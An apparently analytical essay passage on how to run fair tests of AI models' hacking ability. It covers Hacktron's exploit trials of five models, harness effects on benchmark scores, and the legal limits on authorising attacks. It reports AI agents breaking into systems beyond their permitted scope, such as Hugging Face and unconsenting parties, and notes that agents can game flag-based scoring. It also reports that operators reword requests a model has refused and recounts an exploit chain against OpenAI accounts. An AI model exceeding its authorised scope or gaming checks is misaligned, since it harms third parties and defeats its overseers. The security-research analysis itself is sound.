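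"Used AI" could also mean very different things. KillaBoi might have asked a chatbot to explain an error message, or had a model write the exploit while he corrected its mistakes. He might have given an agent the server's address and left it to work alone. He would have got the same key each time, and Pavur's log of `print-flag` could have looked the same. Cases in the middle are common. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, a post on Hacktron's site, describes how a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working exploit for part of the Chrome browser with "limited nudges". A reader would need to know what the nudges were to judge how much of that success was due to the model.

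A variation on the calculation for the untouched wallet shows how much the presence of human competitors matters. Let *h* be the chance that somebody breaks in without AI, and *c* the chance that a capable AI system, if there is one, breaks in during the same contest. Assume that the two are independent and that an AI system that is not capable never succeeds. Then

P(break-in | capable) = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − c)

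P(break-in | not capable) = h

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is capable, and that c = 0.5. If *h*, the chance that people working without AI would win, is also 50%, a break-in raises the observer's estimate only to 60%. If *h* is 5%, the estimate rises to 91%, and if *h* is zero, to 100%. Nobody has measured *h* for Pavur's server, but it was probably not tiny, because so many people were attacking a flaw that researchers had already explained in public.

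A prize for breaking Bitcoin-style cryptography with a quantum computer ran into the same problem. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* describes how the start-up Project Eleven paid one bitcoin to a researcher who claimed to have broken a 15-bit key on IBM's quantum hardware. A key that short has only about 33,000 possible values. Another researcher, Yuval Adam, replaced the quantum computer with an ordinary source of random numbers, left most of the winner's code alone and still recovered the key. The winner had recovered the key, but the quantum computer seems to have contributed nothing.

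Somebody could adapt Adam's check to AI by repeating a winning attack with the model removed or replaced by a much weaker one. If the attack still worked, the credit would belong to the harness or to the person who prepared it.

### Hacktron's five models

Hacktron removed the human competitors and the crowd. It gave each of five models its own workspace and copy of the target. The target ran MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, and a model could reach it only by sending web requests. Each model received the same working PHP2Shell exploit, built for a different set-up, and had to adapt it and retrieve one flag. This was difficult because the model had to discover details of a machine it could not inspect directly, and because its requests passed through another server before reaching the target.

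Two of the models were frontier models, the most capable their developers offer, and access to them is restricted and monitored. The others were open models, which people can download and run on their own computers.

| Model | Type | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Frontier | Got the flag | 3 h 28 min | $100.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Frontier | Got the flag | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
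| GLM 5.3 | Open | No flag; its attack worked only locally | Over 20 h 13 min | $26.39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | No flag; never completed the first step | Over 20 h 12 min | $4.15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | No flag; never completed the first step | Over 18 h 44 min | $119.94 |

It is reasonable here to credit the models with the two successes, provided that Hacktron's staff did not help. The times are also meaningful, because each one measures how long a single model worked on a reachable target that nobody else was attacking. The three failures are informative too, since the two successes show that a model could do the task.

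Hacktron ran the test to try to explain why so few websites seemed to have been hacked through PHP2Shell. It suggests that exploiting the flaw takes a frontier model, while most criminals can freely use only open models. The results are consistent with the flaw requiring a frontier model, but they cannot show which models criminals have. Hacktron also offers another possible reason, which is that stolen data is hard to turn into money and hacking can lead to prison.

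The gap between the two kinds of model looks large, but Hacktron reports only one result for each model. If all five were equally able and two succeeded by chance, those two would be the frontier models one time in ten. Spending was also very uneven. Two dozen runs like DeepSeek's would have cost about as much as the single Mythos run, and one of them might have worked. Kimi's failure is harder to dismiss, because its run cost more than Mythos's successful one and still did not complete the first step.

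Hacktron also supplied both the flaw and a working exploit, so the test measured only the ability to adapt an attack. Calif's researchers had needed about twelve days with AI tools to find the flaw. This head start makes the frontier models' successes less impressive, and it also makes the open models' failures stronger evidence of their limits. An ordinary attacker would start with less, since many of the exploits in circulation do not work.

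Hacktron has an interest in the result because it sells AI-based security testing and, according to its site, OpenAI is partnering with it to find weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's model came second to Anthropic's, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But a finding that serious attacks need frontier models suits a firm with access to them, and it would be more convincing if somebody without that interest reproduced it.

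### The same model on the public server

While the open models were still working on MediaWiki, Hacktron's author also pointed Mythos at Pavur's server. This run was not controlled, because Mythos could work from Hacktron's collection of exploits for several PHP versions and the author intervened during the attempt.

Mythos had a complete attack working on a nearly identical local copy of the server after 1 hour and 51 minutes. On the public server, it repeatedly extracted information from memory that the rest of the attack needed, but other players were crashing PHP every 30 to 60 seconds, so the attack never had time to finish. The author then asked Mythos to attack during quieter moments, and it wrote a script that attacked as soon as PHP came back up. That failed too, because PHP crashed again before the attack was complete.

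The security researcher LiveOverflow also got a complete attack working locally with GPT-5.6 Sol, though it took him noticeably longer, and he did not win either.

Mythos built a working attack in about half the time it needed for MediaWiki, but traffic from other players stopped it, so anyone judging it by the contest alone would have recorded a failure. Even if it had won, a report that "the AI broke in" would have left out the author's suggestion about timing and the exploits Hacktron had already collected.

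Pavur's count includes Hacktron among the tens of thousands of entrants who failed, so the single winner was not the only entrant with a working attack. This is consistent with his "Not yet", which was about unskilled attackers, because Hacktron's author is an expert.

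## What must the rules settle before the test begins?

Before an attack test begins, everyone involved needs to agree on the claim being tested, what resources the AI system will have, and which results would count for or against the claim. This leaves the losing side fewer grounds to dispute the result. Belshe and Pavur settled little of this beforehand, so people who agreed about what had happened in their challenges could still argue about what it meant.

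### Who has to agree

Four parties should accept the rules: the challenger, who asserts or doubts that an AI system can carry out some attack; the system's developer or another operator, who makes the attempt; the target's owner, who permits it; and a referee, who decides what happened. Belshe was both the challenger and the head of the company that guarded the coins. One person can hold both roles, but neither he nor Anthropic could also have been the referee.

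A test doesn't always need the developer's agreement, since anyone can download an open model and attack their own server with it. But the developer may then object that the operator used the model badly, and without agreed rules it is hard to tell whether the objection is valid.

A dare is a test of someone only if they accept it. Anthropic did not publicly accept Belshe's dare, so there is no known attempt by Anthropic to evaluate. If Belshe had offered reasonable terms and Anthropic had refused them without giving a reason, that might have been informative, but the post offered hardly any terms and no clear legal permission.

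### Opponents who design the test together

Psychologists have a method for disputes like this one, called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. The Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman pioneered it because he was tired of scholars talking past each other. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes the method, the opponents identify exactly where they disagree and agree on what evidence would resolve the disagreement. They then collect that evidence together and publish it jointly, whoever turns out to be right. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that such a project "cannot be driven by only one side of the debate".

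*Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* describes one such arrangement, in which the team behind a controversial study worked with two of their critics and an impartial referee. The team expected students to support restrictions mainly out of hostility to conservative views, while the critics expected concern about academic standards and social harm. Before the new study, the team also named 20% as the level of support for restrictions that they would call a problem. They admitted that this figure was somewhat arbitrary, but an arbitrary threshold is much less troubling when it is set before anyone has seen the data, because nobody can choose it to fit the results.

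Adversarial collaboration seems to work reasonably well for people who finish. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration, largely because they had to argue about methods at the start, but serious conflicts were rare. One team avoided them by leaving the analysis to a neutral co-author. Few projects produced a clear winner. One participant said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". These results probably make the method look better than it is, since nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

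Even a thorough joint test may not settle a dispute. In a project called COGITATE, supporters of rival theories of consciousness agreed on an experiment for which their theories predicted different results. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* cites the outcome as a sign that such projects may fail to eliminate theories, partly because scientists can revise a theory to fit new evidence. A dispute about hacking should be easier to settle, because it is much easier to tell whether an agent retrieved a flag than whether a brain scan supports a theory of consciousness. But a sceptic who loses can still retreat from "AI can't do this" to "AI can't do this to a real company", unless the original claim was precise enough to prevent it.

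### Publishing the plan first

Researchers can make such retreats more visible by preregistering a study, which means publishing its plan before they see the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes the practice as specifying the design and analysis beforehand, posting the plan where other people can find it, and later reporting every planned analysis. In an attack test, a published plan stops either side from quietly redefining success after seeing how the agent is doing. If the plan would reveal too much about the target, the organisers can publish a hash of it before the test and the plan itself afterwards, so that anyone can check that the two match.

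Some journals go further and review the plan, then promise to publish the study whatever the results. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* argues that this lets supporters and opponents of a theory agree on the design, which makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the evidence later.

Preregistration does not force anyone to follow the plan. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a study of 16 preregistered psychology papers, which found that the research often departed from its plans. It also points out that strictly following a faulty plan can produce invalid results. Pavur had good reason to change the static page on his server after discovering that nobody could exploit it, but a plan could have required him to announce the change and restart the clock. The rules therefore need a procedure for changing them, which should at least record what changed, when,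 why, and whether anyone had already seen results.

### The exact claim

"AI can hack Bitcoin" could be a claim about Bitcoin's cryptography or about a company that looks after keys. A testable version of the second claim would be that a named model, in a named harness and with its safeguards off, can move coins out of a particular custody system at a cost of less than $5,000 in at least three of ten attempts.

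Without such a sentence, both sides can claim to be right, as OverSoft and McAfee did over the Bitfi wallet.

The parties should also write down the result they expect. If Belshe and Anthropic both predicted that Claude would fail, they would have no disagreement for the test to resolve, and they would learn this before paying for the test. They might then look for a different target that they disagreed about.

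### The model and its harness

The rules should specify the model's exact version, its settings and the harness, not just a name such as "GPT-6 Astra", because the same model can look mediocre in one harness and nearly perfect in another.

The clearest example comes from a reasoning benchmark rather than an attack test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, published on the same day, of 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra got the lower score with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. In that harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra got the higher score with a harness that used features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the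 next and condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

At every effort setting that ARC Prize tried, Astra scored higher and cost less with OpenAI's features.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher number, but its objection was reasonable, since the harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every move. ARC Prize also has a good reason for using a plain shared harness, because it lets people compare different developers' models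 on equal terms. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

The labels are necessary because readers may otherwise compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

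Harnesses also affect the results of attack tests. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave AI models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tested each model in up to three setups. One was a plain shared harness, and another added automatic coaching, such as a message telling a model to continue if it stopped early. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained limited control of V8's memory with 13 of the flaws in the plain harness and 22 with coaching. But the same coaching lowered the count for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, apparently in part because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

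For GPT-5.5 alone, Lee and Brumley also tried OpenAI's own coding tool. GPT-5.5 took full control only with this tool, and with only one flaw, so the evidence for the tool is thin. The difference in cost is more striking, at $10 for an average run with OpenAI's tool and $51 in the plain harness. The choice of model still mattered more, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview took full control with 18 flaws in the plain harness. These scores are already out of date, since the programmer Simon Willison says OpenAI reports 100% on ExploitBench for Astra, but the method remains useful. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports that a separate system, CHECKMATE, improved success by more than 20% and cut costs by more than half with the same model.

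Cryptographers ran into the same problem when they compared the speed of ciphers, as *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) describes. During the AES competition, one researcher reported that Rijndael, the eventual winner, needed 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt a block of data on a Pentium. Another team reported 320. That team also found Rijndael faster than a rival called CRYPTON, but the US government's tests found CRYPTON faster on the same type of processor. The most likely explanation is that some people had written better software than others, so the tests partly measured the programmers' skill. Bernstein thinks a speed contest should count the fastest available software for each cipher, because people who care about speed will use it.

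For AI, the right choice depends on the claim. If the claim is about what an attacker could achieve, Bernstein's argument applies, and the developer should be free to use its best harness. If the claim is that one model is better than another, a shared harness is easier to defend. *Cochise* (2026) describes a small shared harness that can run models from several developers and log and block actions. When the parties have the resources, they should use both kinds of harness and publish both results.

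### Safeguards

If a model refuses to attack, one side will say it failed and the other will say it behaved properly. The rules can prevent this argument by specifying whether the safeguards are on and requiring a separate count of refusals. After each ExploitBench run, a program searches the records for obvious refusals.

If the model is tested with safeguards on, the rules must also specify whether the operator may reword a request that the model has refused. A test that allows fifty rewordings partly measures the operator's skill at getting past refusals. If the safeguards are off, whoever publishes the result should state this wherever the score appears.

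### What the agent knows at the start

Finding an unknown flaw, exploiting a known one and adapting somebody else's exploit are different tasks. Hacktron, for example, supplied a working exploit, while ExploitBench supplied a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, but no exploit. If the rules don't specify which task the test covers, supporters can present success at an easier task as evidence of success at a harder one.

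The rules of Pwn2Own, a long-running hacking contest, required every flaw in an entry to its October 2026 event in Cork to be unpublished and unreported. The organiser was the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that pays researchers for previously unknown flaws. If the organ iser or the product's maker could show that it already knew of a flaw, the organiser could still accept the entry for a smaller prize. The targets ran the latest patched software in its default configuration, so nobody could win by attacking an old version or an unusual set-up.

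AgentCTF is closer to a test of whether AI systems can carry out attacks, because entrants built AI agents instead of doing the hacking themselves. The research centre Berkeley RDI organised the contest, in which the agents attacked known flaws in AI and web software. According to Berkeley RDI's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), entrants could practise on ten public tasks, but the final score also included ten hidden ones. The hidden tasks changed the ranking considerably. The team DeoGaze had the best public score, 4.9, but its overall average was 4.0, which implies about 3.1 on the hidden tasks. Lyraix AI scored 4.2 on both sets and would have won on the hidden tasks alone. CyberForge took first place with the best overall average.

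Hidden tasks show whether an agent works beyond the examples its builders tuned it on, but the model's training data may still include descriptions of the flaws being tested. AgentCTF, for example, drew all its tasks from previously disclosed flaws.

### Human help

Pwn2Own contestants must start the whole attack with one command and then not intervene. For example, the rules forbid a contestant from taking a password revealed by the first stage of an attack and pasting it into the second stage by hand. Any such interaction counts as a failed attempt unless the organisers have agreed otherwise.

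This rule covers only the demonstration. Contestants may have spent months writing the exploit with any help they liked. People may have devised an attack that runs without human help, so a test of an AI system has to control the preparation as well. For example, people could build the harness before they know the target, and do nothing after the start except restart broken equipment. They should log every message to the agent. Hacktron's author gave Mythos useful expert advice when he suggested waiting for quieter moments on Pavur's server, but that would have broken a rule against helping after the start.

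Automatic coaching is easier to defend because everyone can read the messages beforehand and every model can receive the same ones. But ExploitBench found that the same message can help one model and harm another, so the description of the harness should include the coaching.

### Time and money

For each task, AgentCTF gave agents $10 of model credit and 15 minutes to produce an exploit. Pwn2Own gives contestants three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour, but they arrive with their exploit already written.

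AgentCTF's limits make it affordable to run many teams on many tasks, but they would hide much of what agents can do on harder targets. In Hacktron's test, Mythos took almost three and a half hours and $100 to get its flag. Under AgentCTF's limits, that run would have counted as a failure, so failing after 15 minutes doesn't show that an agent would fail with more time.

Lee and Brumley instead limited each run to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They argue that a spending limit penalises models with higher prices and that a time limit penalises those whose servers are slow that day. In another benchmark, which had a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. These are good reasons to limit turns when comparing models, although turns aren't perfectly equal either, since some models write about three times as much per turn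 as others. Real attackers are also limited by money and time, so anyone worried about criminals would want to know that a run cost an average of $204 for Mythos Preview and 77 cents for the cheapest model. A sensible compromise is to limit whichever quantity the claim mentions and to record turns, spending and time in every case.

### The number of attempts

Organisers who can stop a test whenever they like may stop when the results look best. If they run an agent until it succeeds and then announce the success, readers can't tell whether it took two attempts or two hundred. The rules should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, on statistical grounds, and define an attempt, including whether a run that crashes after five minutes counts.

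The rules should also say how to combine results from repeated runs. ExploitBench ran each model three times on each flaw and counted only the best result. That suits its purpose of finding the limit of what a model can do. But for the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview used to take full control, it typically succeeded in two runs out of three. Both "it can exploit this flaw" and "it exploits this flaw two times in three" are fair summaries, and a developer and a sceptic would probably pick different ones if they chose after the test.

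The organisers of Pwn2Own, which was not designed to measure success rates, decide the order of attempts by random draw (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). Once somebody breaks a target, nobody else can try it for that prize. The draw prevents arguments about who goes first, but a contestant further down the list may never get to show a working attack.

### Success and partial success

A flag is a good test of success only if an agent can't easily get it without carrying out the attack. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* mentions an argument that agents can exploit a scoring system based only on flags, and that testers should grade the agents' behaviour too. ExploitBench makes cheating harder by generating new secret values for each check, so an agent can't pass by printing an answer it found earlier.

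Lee and Brumley also give credit for partial success. They divide an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. In the plain harness, neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 completed an attack on any flaw, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored both zero. Scoring by steps distinguishes them, because GPT-5.5 gained limited control of memory with 13 flaws and Haiku with none.

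Partial credit matters most when complete success is rare. It also addresses Schneier's old complaint that contests ignore attacks which weaken a system without breaking it. But the organisers have to list the steps that earn credit beforehand, because otherwise a team that failed can point to something impressive that its agent nearly did.

### When to stop

A run should obviously end when the agent succeeds or exhausts its budget. It is harder to decide what to do about outages, agents that give up early, and agents that leave the permitted scope. Pwn2Own's organisers may extend a contestant's time if a network failure outside anyone's control interrupts an attempt. Pavur's entrants had no such protection when his hosting company took the server down.

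An agent that leaves its scope should be stopped at once, but the rules also need to define how to score its run. It makes more sense to record the run as a scope violation, and to report the number of these separately, than to count it as a failed attack, since the agent may have been doing well until then.

### Who settles disputes

At Pwn2Own, the organisers alone decide what counts as success, and their decision is final. Employees of Trend Micro, which runs the contest, can't enter. Letting the organisers decide is quick, and contestants seem willing to accept it, perhaps because the organisers want to buy good exploits and would soon lose contestants by cheating them. It would not work for Belshe and Anthropic, since neither would let the other decide.

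CAESAR, a cipher competition that Bernstein organised, had a more open procedure. A committee of experts chose the winners based on published analyses, and designers who disagreed with an analysis had to reply in public. Anyone who lobbied the committee privately could expect to be disqualified. Bernstein was the committee's non-voting secretary. Members did not have to publish analyses of their own, because he feared that requiring them to would deter experts from joining.

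Bernstein had reasons to worry about hidden influence. In the 1970s, the US government held a competition to choose its first standard cipher, DES, and the National Security Agency publicly denied tampering with the design. But according to an internal history, parts of which became public from 2008 onwards, the agency had worked with IBM on the cipher and pressed for a key of 48 bits instead of 64, and they settled on 56. A shorter key is easier to find by trying every possibility. The parties to an AI test should therefore disclose who is paying them and what they stand to gain. Disclosure won't catch somebody who lies, as he recognises, so it also helps if the referee has to give public reasons for each decision.

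Refereeing carefully takes a lot of work. Pwn2Own's staff check each entry, set up the equipment and watch the attack live. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that the organisers closed registration early for the May contest because they could not handle any more entries. AgentCTF's organisers could check entries with less work by rerunning the submitted agents, although an agent may behave differently the second time.

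### Publishing the failures

The parties should agree before the test starts to publish every run by a fixed date, because developers have a reason to hide disappointing results, and so do owners whose systems were easy to rob. Owners need time to repair flaws, so the rules might let them delay publishing the technical details, but not the number of successful attacks.

Contests often do a poor job of reporting unsuccessful attempts. AgentCTF's results page lists the top five teams, which is what most people want to know, but anyone judging how well AI agents attack software would also want to see the teams that made no progress.

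### An illustration: a fair wallet test

The following hypothetical example shows how these rules might apply to a redesigned version of Belshe's challenge. No one has run this version, and its numbers are only plausible choices.

The custody company builds a replica of its system on a closed network, using the same software and procedures but new keys. The replica holds worthless coins on a private copy of the Bitcoin network. As with BitGo's usual wallets, a payment needs signatures from two of three keys. Simulated employees approve payments by following the company's written procedures.

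| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Claim | From a given starting position, the agent can move the coins in at least three of ten runs |
| Model and harness | One exact model version, in the developer's best harness and in a shared harness |
| Safeguards | Off, under vetted access; the referee counts any refusals separately |
| Information | The documents that a client of the company would have |
| Human help | None after the start, except to restart broken equipment |
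| Time and money | 72 hours and $5,000 of model usage per run |
| Attempts | Ten for each starting position in each harness, 60 in all |
| Success | A valid payment to an address that the referee chooses at the start of the run |
| Partial success | Reading restricted data on the signing service, or obtaining one of the two signatures |
| Stopping | Success, an exhausted budget, the agent giving up, or any action outside the scope |
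| Disputes | The referee decides and publishes reasons |
| Publication | All 60 results within 30 days; details of flaws after repair, or within 90 days at the latest |

The spending limit is more than ten times the median cost of Astra's successful attacks on AISI's range. If every run used its full budget, model usage would cost $300,000, about a twentieth of what Belshe put in his wallet.

The test uses three starting positions because a single one could hide most of what an agent can do. An agent that never finds the signing service can't show whether it could break in. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) calls this a masking effect, in which an early mistake makes an agent look incapable of the later stages of an attack too. *PentestEval* (2025) deals with this by giving a model an expert's answer to each stage before testing the next. The wallet test does something similar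 by starting the agent further inside the system.

In the hardest position, the agent knows only the wallet's address. In the next, it can send requests over the network to the signing service, the software that prepares and signs payments, but it has no password. In the last, which security testers call an assumed breach, it already controls one ordinary employee's computer.

| Starting position | If the coins move | If the coins stay |
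|---|---|---|
| Address only | Extraordinary, if true: the agent may have broken the cryptography or found a fault in how the company creates keys. The referee should first look for a leak. | Almost nothing, since most capable attackers would also fail |
| Network access to the signing service | The agent can get through this service without a password. It may still be unable to reach such a service at a real company. | Some evidence that this agent can't break this service within the budget, provided that a known attack works |
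| Control of one employee's computer | The agent can turn one compromised computer into a theft. It has not shown that it can compromise the first computer. | Stronger evidence of the agent's limits, provided that a known attack works, because it began with so much help |

The organisers can't demonstrate a known attack for the address-only position, because nobody has one. They could reasonably run it fewer times and spend the money elsewhere. It is still worth including, because Belshe's post put everybody in that position, and because it lets readers compare the same agent with and without a way in.

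Comparing results across the positions would tell people more than any single result. If an agent moved the coins in eight of ten runs from the employee's computer and in none from the network, this would suggest that the agent is good at stealing coins once inside, and that the company should worry more about its laptops than about its signing service. If the agent repeatedly obtained one signature but never two, dividing the keys would have prevented the theft, but the agent would still have beaten part of the system.

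Belshe might object that a replica is not "for real". The referee could partly answer this by confirming that the replica runs the same software with the same settings. But simulated employees don't get tired or panic, as real ones do, so the replica might be harder to rob than the company. It might also be easier to rob if nobody plays the company's security staff, who might have noticed the intrusion. The parties would have to decide beforehand whether to include defenders, and a test of a claim about robbing a working custody company should probably include them.

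## Who can authorise the attack, and how is the AI kept within that permission?

A public attack test needs permission from the owner of every system that the AI may touch, and usually from the model's developer. Keeping an agent within these permissions is harder than getting them, which is mostly paperwork. In 2026, agents run by Anthropic and by AISI attacked people and organisations that had not agreed to a test.

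### What the law counts as unauthorised

The main law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally getting into a computer without authorisation or going beyond one's authorised access. A first offence of this kind normally carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for private financial gain. A prosecutor might argue that a prize counts as financial gain.

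In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorised access. A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A tester's list of permitted systems therefore matters more than any statement of good intentions.

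Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. Researchers qualify if their only purpose is to test, investigate or correct a flaw, they try to avoid harm, and they use what they learn mainly to make that type of system safer. This protection is limited because state prosecutors and private litigants can still bring cases, and the department can change its policy. Someone who attacks a wallet in the hope of keeping $6 million may also struggle to show that research was their only purpose.

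Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to try to access programs or data when you know you have no authority to do so. Authority has to come from somebody entitled to control access "of the kind in question", so permission to read one set of records does not cover another. The Act has no defence for security research in the public interest, so a researcher who promptly reports every flaw may still have committed an offence. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws within certain safeguards. Until Parliament passes one, testers in Britain need consent beforehand.

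Both laws depend on what a person intended or knew, and neither treats an AI model as a person. An operator who sincerely believed a network was closed would probably lack the intention these crimes require if an agent escaped from it. The operator could still face civil claims or action by regulators. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to examine whether its safety controls had violated state consumer protection law, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

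### What "go get it" permits

A social media post can count as consent because neither law requires a signed contract. Belshe runs BitGo, so anyone who moved the 100 bitcoin could reasonably cite his invitation if accused of stealing the coins. The invitation would be a much weaker defence for breaking into BitGo's servers to get to them, because he had not said that anyone could enter the servers. Belshe addressed the post to Anthropic, so anyone else would have to argue that he had invited the public.

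Even a carefully written invitation from Belshe could not have authorised access to every system an attacker might pass through. An American appeals court considered a similar problem in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and Facebook users had given it permission to use theirs. The court held that its access became unauthorised after Facebook told it to stop, because the users' consent could not override Facebook's objection to the use of its own computers.

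Pavur had a milder version of this problem with "Steal My Bitcoin". He could invite people to attack the software on his rented server, but his hosting company owned the machines and network, and it twice took the site down. Some hosts give limited permission in advance. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets customers test their own systems on many of its services without asking, but forbids attempts to overwhelm them with traffic.

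| Other party | What the target's owner can't permit on its behalf |
|---|---|
| Cloud host | Attacks on shared equipment, or traffic heavy enough to affect other customers |
| Supplier | Tampering with software that the supplier also distributes to other people |
| Employee | Getting into a personal phone, private email account or home network |
| Customer | Reading or copying data that the customer entrusted to the company for another purpose |

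Organisers can ask each of these parties for consent, but a large company may have hundreds of suppliers and millions of customers. Building a replica that contains none of their systems or data is usually easier.

### Permission from the model's developer

An AI developer doesn't have to help with an attack just because the system's owner has consented to it. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to compromise computer systems, but allows work such as looking for flaws with the owner's consent. OpenAI's policies also forbid breaking into other people's systems. Safeguards enforce these policies only roughly, because a filter can't check whether a tester's contract with the owner is genuine. The public version of a model may therefore refuse to help a tester who has the legal right to proceed.

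Vetted access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are meant to solve this problem, but the most capable models may be harder to get. According to Newsit's *Ερευνητές «χάκαραν» την OpenAI με τη βοήθεια του Claude*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a limited number of vetted organisations, and designed Fable 5 as a safer version for wider use. In June 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to suspend access to both models on national security grounds, and Anthropic restored it only in early July. A contest running that month would have needed a rule for entrants who lost access to their model.

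If the target system's owner consents, anyone can attempt a public challenge with a public model, but they may only measure how often the model refuses. They can also download an open model, which has no server-side filter to stop them, though the law still applies. A serious attempt with a frontier model generally has to come from its developer or from someone with vetted access. Vetted users can lose their access if they misuse it, so an organiser who wants them to enter should give them proof of permission to show the developer. A signed document that names the systems, the dates and the person who authorised the test would be enough, but a post on X probably would not.

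A developer can vet a researcher's identity and the sort of work they do, but it can't easily check each target.

### Did Hacktron go too far?

Hacktron, the firm that tested five models on PHP2Shell, also broke into OpenAI accounts with the help of Claude. Its researchers used a configuration of Claude that relaxes some cyber restrictions for authorised researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. They therefore seem to have had Anthropic's permission to use the model for security work, but it is disputed whether they had permission from the owners of the systems they entered.

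In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), researchers using the online names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob describe an attack that started with OpenAI's community forum, which is hosted by another company, Discourse. A flaw in an image-processing library gave them control of the forum's server. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-in system, then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees. Some of those accounts had connections to OpenAI's internal code.

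They published this account in September, but the break-in took place on 25 July, and the order of events that day matters to the argument:

| Time on 25 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron gains control of the forum's server |
| 08:00–10:00 | It submits a report to OpenAI's bug bounty |
| 13:30–15:30 | It enters employee accounts, proposes a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code as proof, updates the report and stops |
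| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the problem on its side |

Hacktron reported the library flaw to Discourse the same day, and Discourse had a fix ready by 27 July. OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty on 1 September.

In a comment attached to the award, OpenAI said that it had "explicitly excluded" testing of the Discourse-hosted forum from its bounty programme, and that it was paying for the flaw in its own sign-in system, not for what Hacktron had done to Discourse. On this view, the first step of the attack was out of scope. Discourse has a bounty programme too, but permission to look for flaws in its software would not necessarily extend to a customer's live forum. The last step is also open to objection, because Hacktron entered employees' accounts after it had submitted its first report, and it could probably have demonstrated the sign-in flaw on an account of its own.

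Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, said in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, "We are the good guys." He said they wanted to help OpenAI by finding gaps in its security, and then to get access to one of its cyber models with fewer guardrails. rootxharsh and colleagues say they designed their proof to avoid learning anything sensitive. OpenAI thanked them, revoked the affected sign-in tokens and now partners with Hacktron. A test confined to OpenAI's own servers probably would not have found this route, because it began at a supplier. A demonstration on Hacktron's own account would have shown that the sign-in flaw existed, but not that it led to OpenAI's internal code.

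Newsit describes the work as authorised testing, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's comment, at least for the attack on the forum. Hacktron reported its findings quickly and apparently did no harm, which is good evidence that it acted in good faith, but a payment five weeks later doesn't make the attack authorised retroactively. The case for entering the staff accounts is a little stronger, since OpenAI ran those systems itself and evidently valued the finding. Even so, OpenAI already had Hacktron's report, so Hacktron could have asked before going further.

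The dispute shows why excluding suppliers from a test's scope is awkward. The test may then miss the easiest way in, but the target's owner has no right to authorise attacks on suppliers. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that some tests in OpenAI's separate bounty for AI safety problems must comply with third parties' terms of service. An organiser who wants suppliers in scope should persuade the important ones to sign the authorisation.

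### Three incidents, then four

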